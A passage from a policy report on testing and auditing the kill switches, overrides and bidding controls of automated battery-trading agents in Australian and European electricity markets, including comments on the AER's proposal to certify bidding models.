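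| Event | Latest time after the alarm | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trader decides to stop and presses the switch | 1 min 30 s | Control room log |
| Agent's last bid leaves | 1 min 40 s | Log of the program that holds the market login |
| AEMO accepts the fallback bid | 2 min 30 s | AEMO's acknowledgement |
| Battery starts to follow the fallback | 7 min 30 s | AEMO's dispatch target |
| Battery reaches the fallback output | 12 min 30 s | Meter at the grid connection |

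The battery also fails the drill if the agent sends another bid after the stop, or if the trader needs the supplier's help to finish.

An owner who can bear a loss of only $250,000 would reach that limit after 6.5 minutes at full output. Under AEMO's timetable, a correction may take longer than that to take effect, even if someone reacts instantly. This owner has to reduce the possible loss, for example with a pre-submission check that lets the agent sell no more than 10 MWh cheaply before a forecast price spike.

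An override drill can be simpler. On a quiet morning, the manager asks the trader to forbid, for one hour, any sales below $5,000, and checks that the agent's next ten bids obey. The manager then checks whether the trader gets a warning before the limit expires, and looks at the agent's next bid before handing back control.

Drills are cheap compared with the losses they might prevent. If a full stop delays the sale of 50 MWh and the price falls from $100 to $80 per MWh, the drill costs $1,000. But a drill can't fully reproduce the pressure of ten alarms going off at once. Traders who know their company runs drills may also press the switch more readily than they would if they thought a $1 million sale was at stake.

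### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose each stop has the same chance p of failing. The chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest failure rate still compatible with n successes, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
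| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

Thirty clean drills are useful, but they don't show that the stop is reliable, because the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is still 9.5%. At that rate, a company that needs to stop the agent twice a year, not counting drills, would have a failed stop about every five years. One failure among the 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%, so the company must count every failure, including drills that were too slow, and can't just repeat a drill until it passes.

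A company with ten batteries could collect 300 results in two and a half years, but the results may not be independent. If it stops all ten batteries through the same login service in one drill, it has tested that service only once. The drills must also be realistic. Three hundred successes on weekday mornings with the most experienced trader are weak evidence that a stop would work at 3 am on a Sunday. The manager should therefore choose dates and shifts at random and disable the main connection in some drills. Older results also become less relevant when the stop program changes.

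The company can test the software separately, since a computer can run 300 simulated stops overnight. Those tests can support a claim that the program rarely fails under the simulated conditions, but the evidence about how people perform will still come from a few dozen drills.

### An auditor's table

An auditor needs records that the company can't easily rewrite. Bid data and invoices from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) and readings from the meter at the grid connection are more useful than the agent's own reports. Tesla told the Australian Energy Regulator that bidding software already helps companies check dispatch against AEMO's invoices, and that audit logs show when a person intervened. An auditor can use the invoices to test those logs.

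Tracing should go in both directions. Checking bids in AEMO's data against the company's log reveals missing records, and checking log entries against AEMO's data reveals bids that never reached the market.

The sample sizes in this table are suggestions for one battery.

| Control | Evidence | Sampling method | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the standing bid | Company's copy and AEMO's copy | Compare every bid by computer; inspect 20 differences | Logs that don't match the operator's data |
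| Rebid records | Saved inputs, settings and software version | Rerun 60 random rebids and the ten largest withdrawals | Nobody can reproduce the bids |
| Pre-submission checks | Blocked bids and history of the limits | Send one bad test bid for each limit | No check has ever blocked anything |
| Alarms | Alarm times and responses | 30 alarms, including nights and weekends | One person clears dozens within seconds |
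| Manual override | Override log and the bids that followed | Every override in the past quarter | Nobody has ever used an override |
| Kill switch and fallback | Drill times and AEMO's acknowledgements | All past drills and one surprise drill | Every drill took place at the same hour |
| Access | Account list, staff list and shift roster | Every account | Shared passwords, or accounts of former staff |
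| Software changes | Change log, test reports and approvals | Every change in six months | The live version isn't in the change log |

As with 60 clean drills, if an auditor checks 60 records and finds no errors, nearly 5% of all records could still be wrong. For a battery that rebids in every dispatch interval, that is about 5,000 records a year. It makes sense to have a computer compare the times and quantities of all the bids, so that the auditor can focus on matters of judgement, such as whether the stated reason for a rebid was the real one.

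A warning sign is a reason to look further, not proof of failure. For example, a company that has never overridden its agent may have had a calm year. To look further, the auditor can ask the trader on shift to set an override there and then.

### What outsiders can demand to see

In the EU, a company that trades with algorithms notifies its national regulator through ACER's central register, or directly in Italy, Romania and Slovenia. The notification identifies the company but doesn't show that its controls work. Under Article 5a of REMIT, the regulator can then demand details of the controls and their tests, either regularly or as a one-off, and the company must keep the records for five years.

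Nord Pool recommends keeping records that show which version of an algorithm was active at a given time and who approved it. It also reports signs that a future EU act may require an identifier for the algorithm behind each transaction, which would let a regulator find one algorithm's trades without first asking the company.

National regulators investigate breaches of REMIT and enforce it. ACER also gained powers to investigate certain cross-border breaches in May 2024, according to its non-binding guidance (ACER, 2024).

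Article 9 of the European technical standard on algorithmic trading in financial markets requires firms to assess and validate their own algorithms, governance and continuity plans every year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it. Nord Pool considers a regular review of this kind good practice for physical power trading too, scaled to the size of the business. The weakness is that the firm assesses itself, so a report based only on procedures could miss a broken stop button. Drill results and data from outside the firm would make the report more credible.

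In Australia, the AER's guideline on rebids explains how the regulator requests more information to verify the stated reasons for a rebid. Participants can also voluntarily report their own breaches, using a template described in the AER's *Building trust and confidence*. Because both processes start from a bid or a breach, neither provides evidence about a kill switch that has never been needed, and the regulator might not learn that the switch is faulty until it fails.

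### What regulators have inspected

The AER reviewed a battery's compliance programme for the first time in 2025–26, according to its annual compliance report. It chose the Hornsdale Power Reserve, the battery in the earlier penalty case. The review covered the technical performance standards that a generator must meet to stay connected to the grid. The AER found that Neoen, the battery's operator, had adequate testing and monitoring and a solid understanding of the requirements.

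This is encouraging evidence about Hornsdale's performance testing, but not about bidding controls. The AER's report describes no inspection of a company's bidding limits, overrides or kill switch, though the AER may have asked companies about them in private. Its priorities for 2026–27 include performance standards and the accuracy of declared availability, but don't mention bidding software.

European financial regulators examined controls more directly in their 2024 review of pre-trade limits, described earlier. No comparable review of battery bidding under Article 5a appears to have been published. The Finnish and Lithuanian penalty cases began with mistaken orders, so they don't show how regulators test for failures in advance.

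### Should every model need a certificate?

In March, the AER proposed that participants certify each bidding model and recertify it after material changes. It didn't say who would issue the certificate or what standard a model would have to meet, and much of the opposition depends on what the objectors assumed about those two points.

A certificate could record that the agent passed a published set of tests made up of replayed days and injected faults. This would be feasible, though a supplier might tune its software to those tests, so the regulator would have to keep changing them. Tesla assumed that certification would mean modelling every outcome in the NEM, which the AER didn't ask for and no useful test does. Tesla rightly called this computationally infeasible. With only 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, there are 10^20 combinations, and a computer that tested a thousand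 a second would need about three billion years.

Tesla's warning about delayed fixes is stronger. If a supplier retrains its price forecast every week for 20 separately certified batteries, and each retraining counts as a material change, the participants would need 1,040 certificates a year. A fault found at 6 pm would need fixing before a new certificate could be issued. An exemption for urgent repairs would help, but companies and the AER would have to agree on what counts as urgent. Tesla also fears that the certification work would leave fewer companies able to act as market participants for batteries. It doesn't estimate how many, but small companies would have fewer staff to share the work.

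Tesla prefers a "trust but verify" approach and points out that developers run test suites on the source code whenever they add to it. Participants don't have the same access to the code. But the developer's tests don't show whether a particular customer entered the right settings or can reach the stop button. Finding the changed setting at Hornsdale, for example, would have required testing the battery itself.

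Fluence told the AER that the duty would be slow and expensive for participants and the regulator, without adding transparency or accountability. It also argued that the proposal lacked the detail to count as a proposal. Its objection is persuasive against certifying the model alone, since the same model can behave well with one customer's settings and badly with another's. It is less persuasive against testing the whole system, because Fluence relies on the AER's power to demand explanations for suspicious bids, and those explanations can't show how quickly a trader could stop a later bid.

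The Justice and Equity Centre considers the proposed duties too vague to enforce, and singled out the phrase about interfering with the market's "efficiency and integrity". It worries that they would give a misleading impression that someone is managing the problem. A duty to "govern" a model has the same weakness, but a duty to replace a standing bid within a time limit is specific enough to check.

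General duties can sometimes be enforced, however. In 2024, the Federal Court ordered companies in the AGL group to pay $25 million for breaching rules on overcharging customers and for lacking systems to monitor their compliance. AGL appealed, and the court had not published its decision when the AER reported on the case in July 2026. Because customers had lost money, the failure was easier to prove than an untested kill switch would be.

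EnergyAustralia prefers that companies show the AER their documented systems, override capability and audit trails on request. This would cost less than certification and keep bidding strategies confidential, but it would work only if companies had already collected the evidence. A company that had never held a drill could still submit an impressive procedure, so the AER would have to ask for more than documents to find out whether the procedure had been practised.

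AFMA believes duties modelled on IOSCO's principles for financial markets would be general enough to cover both conventional and AI-based bidding. Such duties would need measurable tests to answer the Justice and Equity Centre's objection.

The AER already checks other energy companies in ways that fall between a certificate and a request. Electricity network companies must send it an annual report on their separation from related businesses, with an assessment by a qualified independent authority. It received 20 such reports for 2025. The AER also sent a compulsory compliance questionnaire to 17 gas pipeline operators, then wrote to 14 of them about their answers. Its concerns included inadequate policies and a missing user guide. A questionnaire works well for finding missing documents, but it could easily fail to reveal that a documented control isn't used in practice.

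Requiring participants to test the controls on their bidding software would be more useful than certifying each model. Participants would replay difficult days and inject faults before a material change, hold unannounced drills, and keep the results for five years. They could make urgent repairs at once and run the full tests within days. The AER could ask for the results or occasionally choose when a drill takes place. At $1,000 a drill, 12 full stops a year would cost a battery's owner about $12,000 in delayed sales, plus staff time. An independent auditor could add considerably to that cost, so a small company might need one only every few years or after a failed drill.
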